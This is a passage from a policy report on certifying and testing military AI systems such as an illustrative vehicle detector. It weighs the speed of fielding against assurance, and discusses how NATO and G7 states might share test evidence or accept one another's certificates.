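The aircraft already has an airworthiness certificate, and adding the detector modifies an approved design. The air force should ask the airworthiness authority to approve the installation with limits on its weight, power, heat and data connections, and to require that the detector can receive video but cannot send anything to the flight controls. Monthly updates within those limits need no new approval, but an update that requires a processor that runs hotter than the limit allows, or that lets the detector steer the aircraft, must go back to the authority. The original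 manufacturer may have to supply interface data for this work, and the air force would normally pay for it.

Weapons approvals are stricter. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) generally requires the same senior approvals for a modification that makes an existing weapon autonomous as for a new autonomous weapon. If the air force let the detector choose targets for the aircraft's missiles, thirty years of safe service would not exempt the change from those approvals.

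Officials may also disagree about what counts as the same system. The Pentagon's September ban on repeating safety reviews of counter-drone weapons applies only while the configuration stays the same and no material change creates a new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The September announcement, reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, doesn't define a material change. One safety officer could treat a retrained model as a new configuration, while another could accept it without another review.

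### Do monthly updates make certification unworkable?

The objection is right about full certification. If 54 flights and the scoring take six weeks, the certificate for the April version arrives after the May version, and the air force has to choose between the certified April version and the uncertified May one.

Supporters of certification reply that the testing body can certify the update process itself, by examining the supplier's data, tests, release rules and rollback, instead of repeating the flights for every version. But good paperwork doesn't prove that the process catches bad updates. The body could test this by secretly submitting versions it had deliberately made worse, for example by training them without any footage of trucks under trees. If the process stopped 29 out of 29, the trial-count formula would support a claim that it stops at least 90% of such faults.

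That claim covers only the kinds of fault the testers thought to plant. It also depends on the supplier following the approved process every month, so the laboratory rather than the supplier should run the replay and hold the footage. A process certificate would therefore have to supplement the annual flights. With those conditions, monthly updates to the detector look workable, because its task stays the same and the laboratory can count its mistakes overnight.

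Updates look much harder to handle for a commercial language model. The developer controls the update process, so the ministry can't solve the problem by certifying a process of its own. A new release is also often a new base model, which always counts as a material change. If the contract allows it, the ministry can keep using the version it has tested and skip releases it has no time to test. It can also skip releases of the detector, collecting updates every month but fielding one every quarter.

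## Does certification slow fielding, and what does skipping it cost?

When an army skips a software release because it has no time to test it, soldiers go without the improvements. If the release would have helped detect targets under the enemy's new camouflage, some soldiers may die without it. If the army instead fields the release untested and it misidentifies civilian lorries as military trucks, civilians may die. Whether certification is worth the delay depends on the size of these losses and how long testing takes.

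### The case for speed

An advantage from AI may not last long. Goussac and Boulanin point to Ukraine, where an enemy can develop countermeasures within months. If a new detector works against enemy camouflage for six months, a three-month test uses up half its useful life. Ukraine turned to cheap drones because it was short of tanks and artillery, and to partly autonomous ones because Russian jamming can cut the link to the operator. A unit in that position may be far better off with a drone that loses its way one time in five than with no drone.

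The casualties of delay are also harder to see. A system that kills the wrong people usually leads to an investigation, but nobody counts the soldiers who died while a useful system waited for a test range. Officials therefore have a personal reason to wait, even when waiting leads to more deaths. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), by a US Navy engineering officer, quotes Hegseth's January memorandum on this trade-off: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

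American weapon programmes are already slow. GAO put the average time to deliver a first capability at about 10 years in 2019, about 12 in 2025 and more than 12 in its 2026 assessment. GAO's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) attributes the slowness to rigid, sequential steps. Certification could easily become another such step.

Suppliers add that heavy procedure drives technology firms away. Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Both firms would profit from lighter rules, but delay is a real problem for small companies. According to Courtney, security approval alone routinely takes the American services three to six months or longer. A start-up with eight months of cash may run out of money if it must also wait for a performance test. If it drops out, the ministry is left with larger firms that can afford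 to wait.

The size of the benefit is the weakest part of this case. Goussac and Boulanin caution that a lack of precise information makes it hard to judge how much AI has contributed in recent wars.

### The case for assurance

Tests reveal faults while they are still fairly cheap to fix. The *FY 2014 Annual Report* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a system for sharing radar tracks on the Navy's E-2D Hawkeye aircraft. Under realistic conditions, the system produced many more duplicate tracks than the existing version and followed aircraft less consistently. The Navy put off full production until engineers could find the causes. Without the tests, crews might have discovered the problem in combat.

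Careful testing can also find faults that an average hides. A targeting system for Navy helicopters appeared to meet its requirements when analysts combined all the results, but separating the results by condition showed that it was failing significantly in some conditions. A vehicle detector could likewise pass on average and still be useless at dusk.

Faults found late can be very expensive. In 2008 GAO reviewed 11 weapon systems with quality problems. One of them, a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle, needed four more years of development at a cost of $750 million. A communications satellite was 18 months late because a supplier had installed some fasteners incorrectly. GAO blamed immature designs and poor manufacturing as well as inadequate testing, so better tests would not have saved all of that time and money.

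Equipment that doesn't suit its users may go unused. In June 2026 GAO reported that the US Army's augmented-reality programme had produced nearly 10,000 headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs and would go into storage. Courtney argues that operators have rejected programmes because testing was too thin for them to learn when to trust the system, though he names no such programme. An analyst who sees the detector miss three trucks in her first week may likewise ignore the next version, even if it is much better.

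Poorly tested systems can also kill the people they are meant to protect. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. DOT&E reports that the US Navy named poorly designed interaction between crews and equipment as a key factor in two ship accidents that killed 17 sailors in 2017. Civilians face similar errors, such as an attack on a farm lorry, and have no say in how much testing is enough.

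### What delays weapon programmes?

The most detailed American evidence is more than a decade old. For its 2014 report, DOT&E studied 115 programmes that were delayed by at least six months and reached a full production decision after 2000. Most had several causes of delay, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 115.

| Cause of delay | Programmes affected, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Faults that testing revealed | 87 |
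| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software, integration or quality control | 61 |
| Very large cost overruns | 34 |
| Problems in running the test itself | 26 |

Problems in running tests were never the only cause of delay. DOT&E concluded that fixing faults delays programmes, and called the idea that testing does so a "common misperception" (DOT&E, 2014). A draft update, *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), covers an air defence system that the United States, Germany and Italy developed together. Its production decision slipped 11 years because of manufacturing and programme problems, including changes in when the three governments would pay.

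The office had an interest in this conclusion. Inside Defense noted at the time that the study could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The statistics are also less conclusive than the office's summary, which said that faults discovered in testing significantly affect the length of a delay. The link for faults found in operational testing narrowly missed the office's own threshold for significance, and the office found no significant link for faults found in developmental testing. Manufacturing, software and integration problems had by far the clearest effect.

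GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), an outside review, reached a similar view of test oversight. The services identified significant disputes with the test office in 42 of the 454 programmes it oversaw in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. GAO examined ten of the 42 and found that the office had valid concerns in every case. Three disputes had considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule, and two of those, over a destroyer and the F-35 fighter, involved hundreds of millions of dollars.

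The same destroyer, the DDG 51 Flight III, is now the best counter-example. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the ship will reach initial operating capability about three years late because of changes in operational test plans. Test planning can therefore cause a long delay, although hiring, supply and design problems have also delayed follow-on ships.

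GAO's December 2025 review called testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it exposes unrealistic plans. Programmes often start with such plans, including optimistic assumptions about how they will perform in tests. A faster route doesn't remove this problem. GAO found in 2026 that some programmes on the middle tier pathway had begun with technology that needed more time to develop.

This evidence is more reassuring for a ministry buying ships than for one buying detection software. DOT&E left out delays of less than six months, so its sample would not include a programme delayed only by a three-month certification. Six weeks of test flights are about 1% of a 12-year programme but longer than the interval between monthly software releases. Testing could well be the main cause of delay for software, and the American studies do not measure that.

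### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, which aimed to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. Citing current and former officials, DefenseScoop (2025) reported that units had received hundreds by the deadline. The Washington Times (2025) gave a similar estimate and said the exact number is classified. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract.

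People close to the programme describe it more favourably. Its former director said the goal was on track when he left a few months before the deadline (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that the programme had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands. Responsible Statecraft, an outlet critical of Pentagon spending, contrasted this with the Congressional Research Service's count of "hundreds". Supporters also say that Replicator changed how the department buys new technology, which would matter more in the long run than the first deliveries.

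Replicator missed its target even though it bought through commercial solutions openings, which avoid the ordinary procurement regulation. The programme still had to meet its testing requirements. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the department has emphasised that it operates within existing policies, including Directive 3000.09. The faster contract route was not enough to field thousands of drones in two years, but the shortfall is not evidence of what buying without tests would achieve. Shephard Media's *What's next for the Pentagon after the Replicator programme?* reports that experts saw unsolved problems in integrating the drones and deciding how forces should use them. The department has published no breakdown of the causes, so outsiders cannot tell how much time testing took or whether more testing would have helped.

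Other uncrewed systems bought at speed failed in 2025. In August, press reports described a US Navy test off California in which one drone boat stalled and another hit it and jumped over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. These accidents do not show how Replicator's own drones performed, but they do show why a buyer would want trials before a crew depends on such a boat in battle, where a collision would do much more harm.

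### Ukraine's Brave1 market

Ukraine has gone further than any G7 state in letting troops buy their own equipment. Its government set up Brave1 in April 2023 to connect the armed forces with technology firms and investors. Units can buy directly from an online marketplace of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, ground robots and AI surveillance systems.

Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 funds or markets them. The review is meant to show that they comply with Ukrainian law, international humanitarian law and NATO-compatible standards. Goussac and Boulanin found limited detail on how it works. It is unclear who carries it out, whether anyone measures error rates, how many products fail and whether an update needs another review. Ukraine's digital ministry has also said it does not intend to propose regulation of AI in defence.

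The marketplace lets Ukraine test products through use in combat, which peacetime armies cannot do. A unit that buys a poor drone finds out within days and can buy another, so bad products should lose customers. This works for visible faults, such as crashes, but works badly for a detector that misses one truck in ten, because nobody sees the missed trucks, or for one that sometimes mistakes a civilian car for a target far behind the front. A G7 army that copied the marketplace in peacetime could buy quickly but would not get daily evidence from combat.

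### When does a three-month test pay for itself?

In a simple model with invented figures, an untested system has a 10% chance of a serious defect, and testing cuts that to 2%. Testing takes three months, and each month of delay costs £4 million in lost military benefit.

The delay costs 3 × £4 million = £12 million. Testing prevents a serious defect 8% of the time, so it pays when 8% of the cost of a defect is more than £12 million:

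cost of a defect > £12 million / 0.08 = £150 million

The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. It would double to £300 million if testing cut the chance of a defect only to 6%. In a war where each month of delay cost £20 million, it would be £750 million. For a small detector whose delay cost £40,000 a month, it would be only £1.5 million, and one mistaken strike could easily do more harm than that.

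The ministry can also give the system to a few units while the test continues. If those units need it most and obtain a quarter of the total benefit, the cost of delay falls to £9 million. A defect among so few users does 5% of the harm it would do across the whole force. With a 10% chance of a defect, early use therefore adds an expected loss of 0.5% of the cost of a force-wide defect. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

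| Cost of a serious defect across the force | Field everywhere now | Test first | Field to a few units during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | £5 million | £13 million | £10.3 million |
| £300 million | £30 million | £18 million | £16.5 million |
| £1 billion | £100 million | £32 million | £34 million |

With these figures, fielding everywhere is cheapest if a defect would cost less than £120 million, limited early fielding is cheapest between £120 million and £600 million, and testing first is cheapest above that. The waiver for dusk patrols over open ground, in the contract with three deliveries, was a small example of limited early fielding. Early users also find faults that laboratory testers did not think to look for, but the model does not include this benefit.

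The model also leaves out the price of the tests and the time needed to fix the defects they find. If each defect took six more months to fix, the £150 million threshold would rise to £174 million. The model assumes that the test never rejects a good system, although a detector that finds 95% of trucks would fail the 54-flight test about three times in four. It also gives every month of delay the same weight, although the first month after an enemy changes its camouflage may matter most.

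Estimating the probabilities is a bigger difficulty. The American studies count delays and disputes, but a ministry cannot use them to estimate how far a test would reduce the chance of a serious defect in a particular AI system. It is also hard to put a monetary value on lives, particularly when one choice endangers the army's soldiers and the other endangers foreign civilians. Some limits apply regardless of costs and benefits. A ministry that has to conduct a legal review cannot skip it to avoid an expensive delay.

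### Can faster buying and assurance go together?

Goussac and Boulanin think the choice between speed and assurance is partly false, because the changes that speed up buying can also improve oversight. Closer contact with suppliers gives officials a chance to ask whether they need AI for the task. Fielding in small steps can make it clear who approved each step. New ways of obtaining assurance can help a ministry build its own capacity to test. Publishing error rates and test methods in advance should also save suppliers from costly redesigns and officials from rounds of document requests.

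US Air Force test officials told GAO that testers had historically not shared findings until someone signed the final report, so engineers started fixing faults late. Sharing results the same day and guaranteeing testers access to data by contract would both save time without removing any tests.

The general claim remains unproven. Goussac and Boulanin's study draws on policy documents, interviews and a workshop, and does not compare the speed or reliability of similar systems bought with and without these measures. They acknowledge that the United States has not publicly resolved the tension between speed and review, and that Britain's 2024 procurement model does not explain how its commitments on responsible AI apply. They also warn that closer contact with suppliers could let industry shape what the military asks for. Small steps save time only if each one needs just a small test, and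 a retrained model may need the full set of test flights.

### Matching the test to the risk

The most common compromise is risk-tiered certification, which requires more evidence for more dangerous uses. Britain's five JSP 936 ratings already sort AI uses by risk but set no time limits for tests. Courtney proposes three tiers for the United States under a joint board, with a time limit for the first two.

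| Tier | Uses | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries, administration | Automated scans and benchmarks within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence analysis, logistics, predicting repairs | Review within 15 days of a model that another service has certified |
| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | Full assurance case, approved jointly, with no fixed time limit |

The 15 days in the second tier cover only one service's check of another's certificate. The original testing must already be done, and the proposal sets no deadline for it. Courtney wants strict deadlines and automatic approval in the first tier to keep the board from becoming a bottleneck. Under his proposal, certification would return to the separate services if the board missed its published deadlines in its first 18 months. He gives no cost estimates and calls their absence a limitation.

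Automatic approval is acceptable for a tool that drafts meeting notes if it follows a completed scan, but approval triggered only by a missed deadline gives no assurance about the tool. People also tend to find riskier uses for low-risk tools. A summariser approved in 72 hours for office documents could soon be summarising intelligence reports for a targeting team, with no change to its software.

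The vehicle detector would belong in the second tier as an aid to analysts and in the third as a source of targets. If analysts copy its alerts into a target list, a programme office in a hurry could argue for 15 days while a cautious tester asked for months. An official outside the programme should therefore assign the tier, base it on the riskiest use the army permits, and record that use on the certificate. If a commander later wants to put the detector to a riskier use, it would first need to pass the higher tier's tests. Limited early fielding could shorten the wait, provided that the early units keep to approved uses.

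## Could the G7 states accept one another's certificates?

A supplier that sells the same system to several governments may have to repeat the same tests for each of them. Suppose Britain, France and Japan all buy the vehicle detector, with the same drone and camera (all figures are invented). Each wants it to work in daylight, at dusk and in one condition of its own: snow for Britain, dust for France and heavy rain for Japan. If each country runs 54 test flights per condition at $10,000 a flight, the three spend $4.86 million on 486 flights. If they test daylight and dusk only once and all accept the result, they need 270 flights and spend $2.7 million.

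Repeating the tests also makes it harder for good products to pass. If the three countries share one set of 54 flights in daylight and one at dusk, with at most one miss allowed in each set, a detector that finds 99% of trucks has an 81% chance of passing at the first attempt, the same as in the contract with three deliveries. If each country runs both sets itself, the detector's chance of passing all six is about 53%.

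Accepting a foreign certificate saves a country money, but it also removes a second check, so a mistake in the shared test affects every country that relies on it. A detector with a detection rate just below 90% has a 2.4% chance of passing one set by luck, and all three countries would then accept it. If each country tested it separately, the chance that it would pass all three tests is about one in 75,000.

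### How NATO members check suppliers for one another

NATO members already do some of this work for each other under STANAG 4107, a standardisation agreement whose current edition dates from June 2025. It covers government quality assurance, in which officials check that a supplier meets the quality requirements in its contract. The agreement is published with NATO's *Mutual Acceptance of Government Quality Assurance* (2025), and a NATO manual (2025) sets out the procedure.

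Suppose France buys the detector from a British firm. French officials put one of NATO's quality standards, the Allied Quality Assurance Publications (AQAPs), into the contract. France's quality authority then records what might go wrong, why, how likely it is and how serious it would be. If inspectors couldn't properly check for one of these problems after delivery, France can ask Britain to check for it at the supplier's premises. Britain may accept all or part of the request, or refuse it. If it accepts, British inspectors plan their checks around the listed risks, warn France of major deficiencies and send a closing report.

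Britain normally does this for free, although it can negotiate a fee if the costs are unusually high. If France later finds a defect, Britain has to help investigate but is not liable. The supplier remains responsible for meeting the contract.

STANAG 4107 requires little of either government, because the buyer writes the requirements and makes the final decision. NATO expressly excludes product acceptance and product certification, such as airworthiness certification, from the arrangement. It is therefore a precedent for trusting another state's inspectors, but not for accepting its certificates.

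France could probably still use it for AI today. France could write the 54 flights into the contract and ask British inspectors to check that the supplier flew them as specified, counted the misses correctly and delivered the version it tested. But inspectors are supposed to understand the supplier's techniques, so Britain might have to refuse if it had nobody who knew machine learning.

Members have not adopted even this modest arrangement uniformly. The United States ratified STANAG 4107 with reservations, according to the American procurement rule, DFARS's *246.406 Foreign governments* (2026). Only authorised users can look up members' reservations on NATO's website. Britain has withdrawn its reservation, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD Policy for Quality* (April 2026 edition). The same edition records that Britain has adopted a NATO software standard that dates from August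 2022.

### What the NATO software standard leaves out

That standard, AQAP-2210 (NATO, 2022), applies to software written for a contract and to commercial or open-source software delivered under it. Suppliers sort software into four categories by the consequences of failure, from catastrophic (A) to minor or negligible (D). They must write a quality plan before work starts, and the buyer can reject it. Testers must be appropriately independent of the developers. With each delivery, suppliers must identify the version, changed components and known faults.

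Two of its rules would be useful for the vehicle detector. The supplier needs the buyer's approval for any change that affects how the software performs, which would cover most retraining. The supplier must also link each software requirement to a test and a result, so the army could trace a claim such as "finds nine trucks in ten at dusk" to the test flights that support it.

However, AQAP-2210 never mentions AI, training data or drift, and it does not specify a number of trials or a confidence level. It requires the supplier to document the design as modules and functions, and to trace requirements to individual components. That works for the software that runs the analyst's display, but nobody can identify which of a model's parameters detect trucks under trees. The standard's definition of software includes data "pertaining to the operation of a computer system". This probably covers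 the model's parameters but not the footage used to train them, so a supplier could comply without recording where its footage came from.

### NATO's planned AI certification standard

NATO's first AI strategy, in 2021, committed members to testing AI for well-defined uses, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". In October 2022 defence ministers agreed to set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member, and tasked it with writing a certification standard for responsible AI (CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*). According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), the board began work on 7 February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of that year.

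It is unclear whether NATO ever issued the standard. The board's mandate refers to compliance with it "once issued". NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 set the broader goal of creating "key elements" of an alliance-wide testing landscape for AI, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). By June 2026 NATO's overview page *Artificial intelligence* listed faster adoption and responsible use among the alliance's four aims.

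Even a finished NATO standard would not have settled whether states accept one another's certificates. NATO describes it as a process standard, so it would cover how an organisation develops AI, not how well a system performs, such as how many trucks a detector finds. Within NATO's organisation, project leaders assess their own compliance with the alliance's AI principles. Member states can choose whether to use the board's tools. The board's mandate also bars it from raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

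NATO can approve a system once for many users when it runs the system itself. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* describes an AI platform that connects command systems across NATO's organisation and can run models from several firms, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta. A NATO board gave the platform full security accreditation after a year of tests that included exercises. The accreditation covers only security, so each model would still need evidence for each use.

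### European, AUKUS and G7 work

The European Defence Agency's working group on trustworthy AI published its results in 2025. One annex, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, contains a ten-step process for establishing whether an AI system is trustworthy and describes existing toolkits, including one from the German test company IABG. A shared process would help French, German and Italian officials understand each other's evidence. The other four G7 states are not members of the agency, which can't oblige any government to accept a test.

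The European Defence Agency also coordinates a network of national test centres, the Defence Test and Evaluation Base. Agency staff suggest that the centres could develop common test procedures and help to cross-certify similar equipment on different platforms. The agency wants to concentrate on best practice first and on common regional or international rules later. It also warns that experts who understand data, AI, control software, mechanics and electronics together are hard to find, which makes sharing testers more attractive.

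The United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, which is not a G7 member, have gone furthest in testing AI together, under their AUKUS defence partnership. In April 2023 they used drones and ground vehicles together in England to detect and track military targets. They exchanged AI models between the three countries' systems and retrained some during flight. Later that year they tested autonomous vehicles in Australia against jamming and other interference. The governments' announcements focused on technical firsts, so the trials are better evidence that allies can run each other's models than that they would accept each other's test results.

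The G7 has said little about testing military AI in its best-known texts. Its 2023 code of conduct calls for companies developing advanced AI to test their systems, but it is voluntary and was not written for defence purchases. At their 2024 summit in Italy, G7 leaders recognised the need for a framework for responsible military AI and welcomed endorsements of the 2023 Political Declaration. Their 2025 statement on AI focused on the economy and public services. It is unconfirmed whether leaders added a commitment on military testing at the June 2026 summit in Évian, France. Up to 2025, the closest thing to a shared commitment was the Political Declaration, which is not a G7 text.

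### What stands in the way

Sharing test data is the most practical obstacle. French footage of trucks in dust could reveal where French drones fly and what their cameras can see. NATO allows members to exchange classified information only under procedures they have already agreed. Each extra copy also makes it more likely that the supplier will see the footage and train on it. The three countries could instead each run the same version of the detector, confirmed by its checksum, on their own footage and share only the scores. The scores would still be sensitive, because they could show an enemy where the detector fails, such as beside trees at dusk. This method also wouldn't work for a language model that runs only on the developer's servers.

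Legal duties limit how far a state can rely on a foreign certificate. Six of the seven states must still conduct their own Article 36 reviews. Their reviewers can use a foreign test report but may need different evidence. Britain, France, Germany and Italy are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, while Canada, Japan and the United States are not.

Governments also classify AI risk differently, so Britain, Japan and the United States could give the same use of the detector different ratings. A certificate that read "low-risk system, approved" would therefore mean little abroad. A certificate that stated the exact use and the evidence would be more useful, because each buyer could apply its own rating.

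Conflicts of commercial interest are harder to fix. Under STANAG 4107 the supplier's government does the checking, and it usually wants its exporters to succeed. This conflict matters more when inspectors judge whether a doubtful alert counts as a hit than when they compare a delivery with a written contract. The buyer's testers may have the opposite bias if a domestic firm sells a rival detector. The two governments could reduce both biases by each scoring the same sample of flights independently and comparing their counts. This wouldn't stop a ministry from preferring a national supplier, and France has already declared defence AI an essential security interest.

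Japan's position outside NATO looks easier to deal with. NATO reserves its mutual service for members and its own agencies, and lists Japan only as a contact. But it recommends that members base agreements with other countries on the same procedure. Japan, Britain and Italy are developing a fighter together, so they have a strong reason to agree on how to test its software. They would still need arrangements for sharing secret test results.

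### Three designs for mutual acceptance

The G7 states could agree on a common test method, share test evidence while each makes its own decision, or fully recognise one another's certificates.

| Design | What governments must agree | What each still does alone | Effect on the detector's three buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test method | How to count hits and misses, and what a certificate must contain | Runs its own tests and makes its own decision | Still 486 flights, but one set of documents and comparable results |
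| Shared evidence | The above, plus rules on secrecy, access to raw results and the supplier's consent | Judges the evidence, tests its own conditions and decides | As few as 270 flights |
| Full recognition | The above, plus pass marks, risk classes, checks on each other's testers and a way to suspend recognition | Legal review, tests of its own conditions and permission to field | 270 flights, and no second judgement on daylight or dusk |

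Civil standards could supply part of a common method. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (November 2025) gives general guidance, and BSI's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024) covers how to evaluate quality. Both came out after NATO's software standard, so NATO could refer to them in a new edition and add military terms such as operating conditions. Neither could settle how many trucks an army's detector may miss. The Pentagon has also worked on online guides to responsible AI for allies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, but a checklist doesn't ensure that two laboratories count results in the same way.

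If the countries share evidence, they can spend the saving on a better test. Suppose each of three countries makes 54 daylight flights and they pool the results. Over 162 flights they could allow nine misses, and a detector that finds just under 90% of trucks would still pass only about 3% of the time. One that finds 95% would pass about 70% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on 54 flights with one permitted miss. The pooled result holds only if all three countries test the same version in similar conditions. Each country should also see its own count, because a detector that fails in Japan could still pass on the pooled count.

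Full recognition would save more paperwork but leave each government dependent on the others' institutions. When the Pentagon cut its operational test office in 2025, an ally bound to accept American certificates would have needed the right to stop accepting them. European military airworthiness authorities manage this dependence partly by examining one another's rules and staff before recognising one another's work, but they share mature technical requirements that AI testers lack.

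Sharing test evidence is the best starting point, because it reduces the number of test flights and still lets each state make its own decision. The *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* recommend that states publish the criteria they use to decide how rigorous their tests should be, where security permits. If Britain, France and Japan did this for vehicle detectors, each could tell whether another's test was strict enough to rely on before asking for the report. Their contracts would also need to include the supplier's permission to share results with named governments. Without it, a firm that failed in France could keep the report from Britain and Japan.
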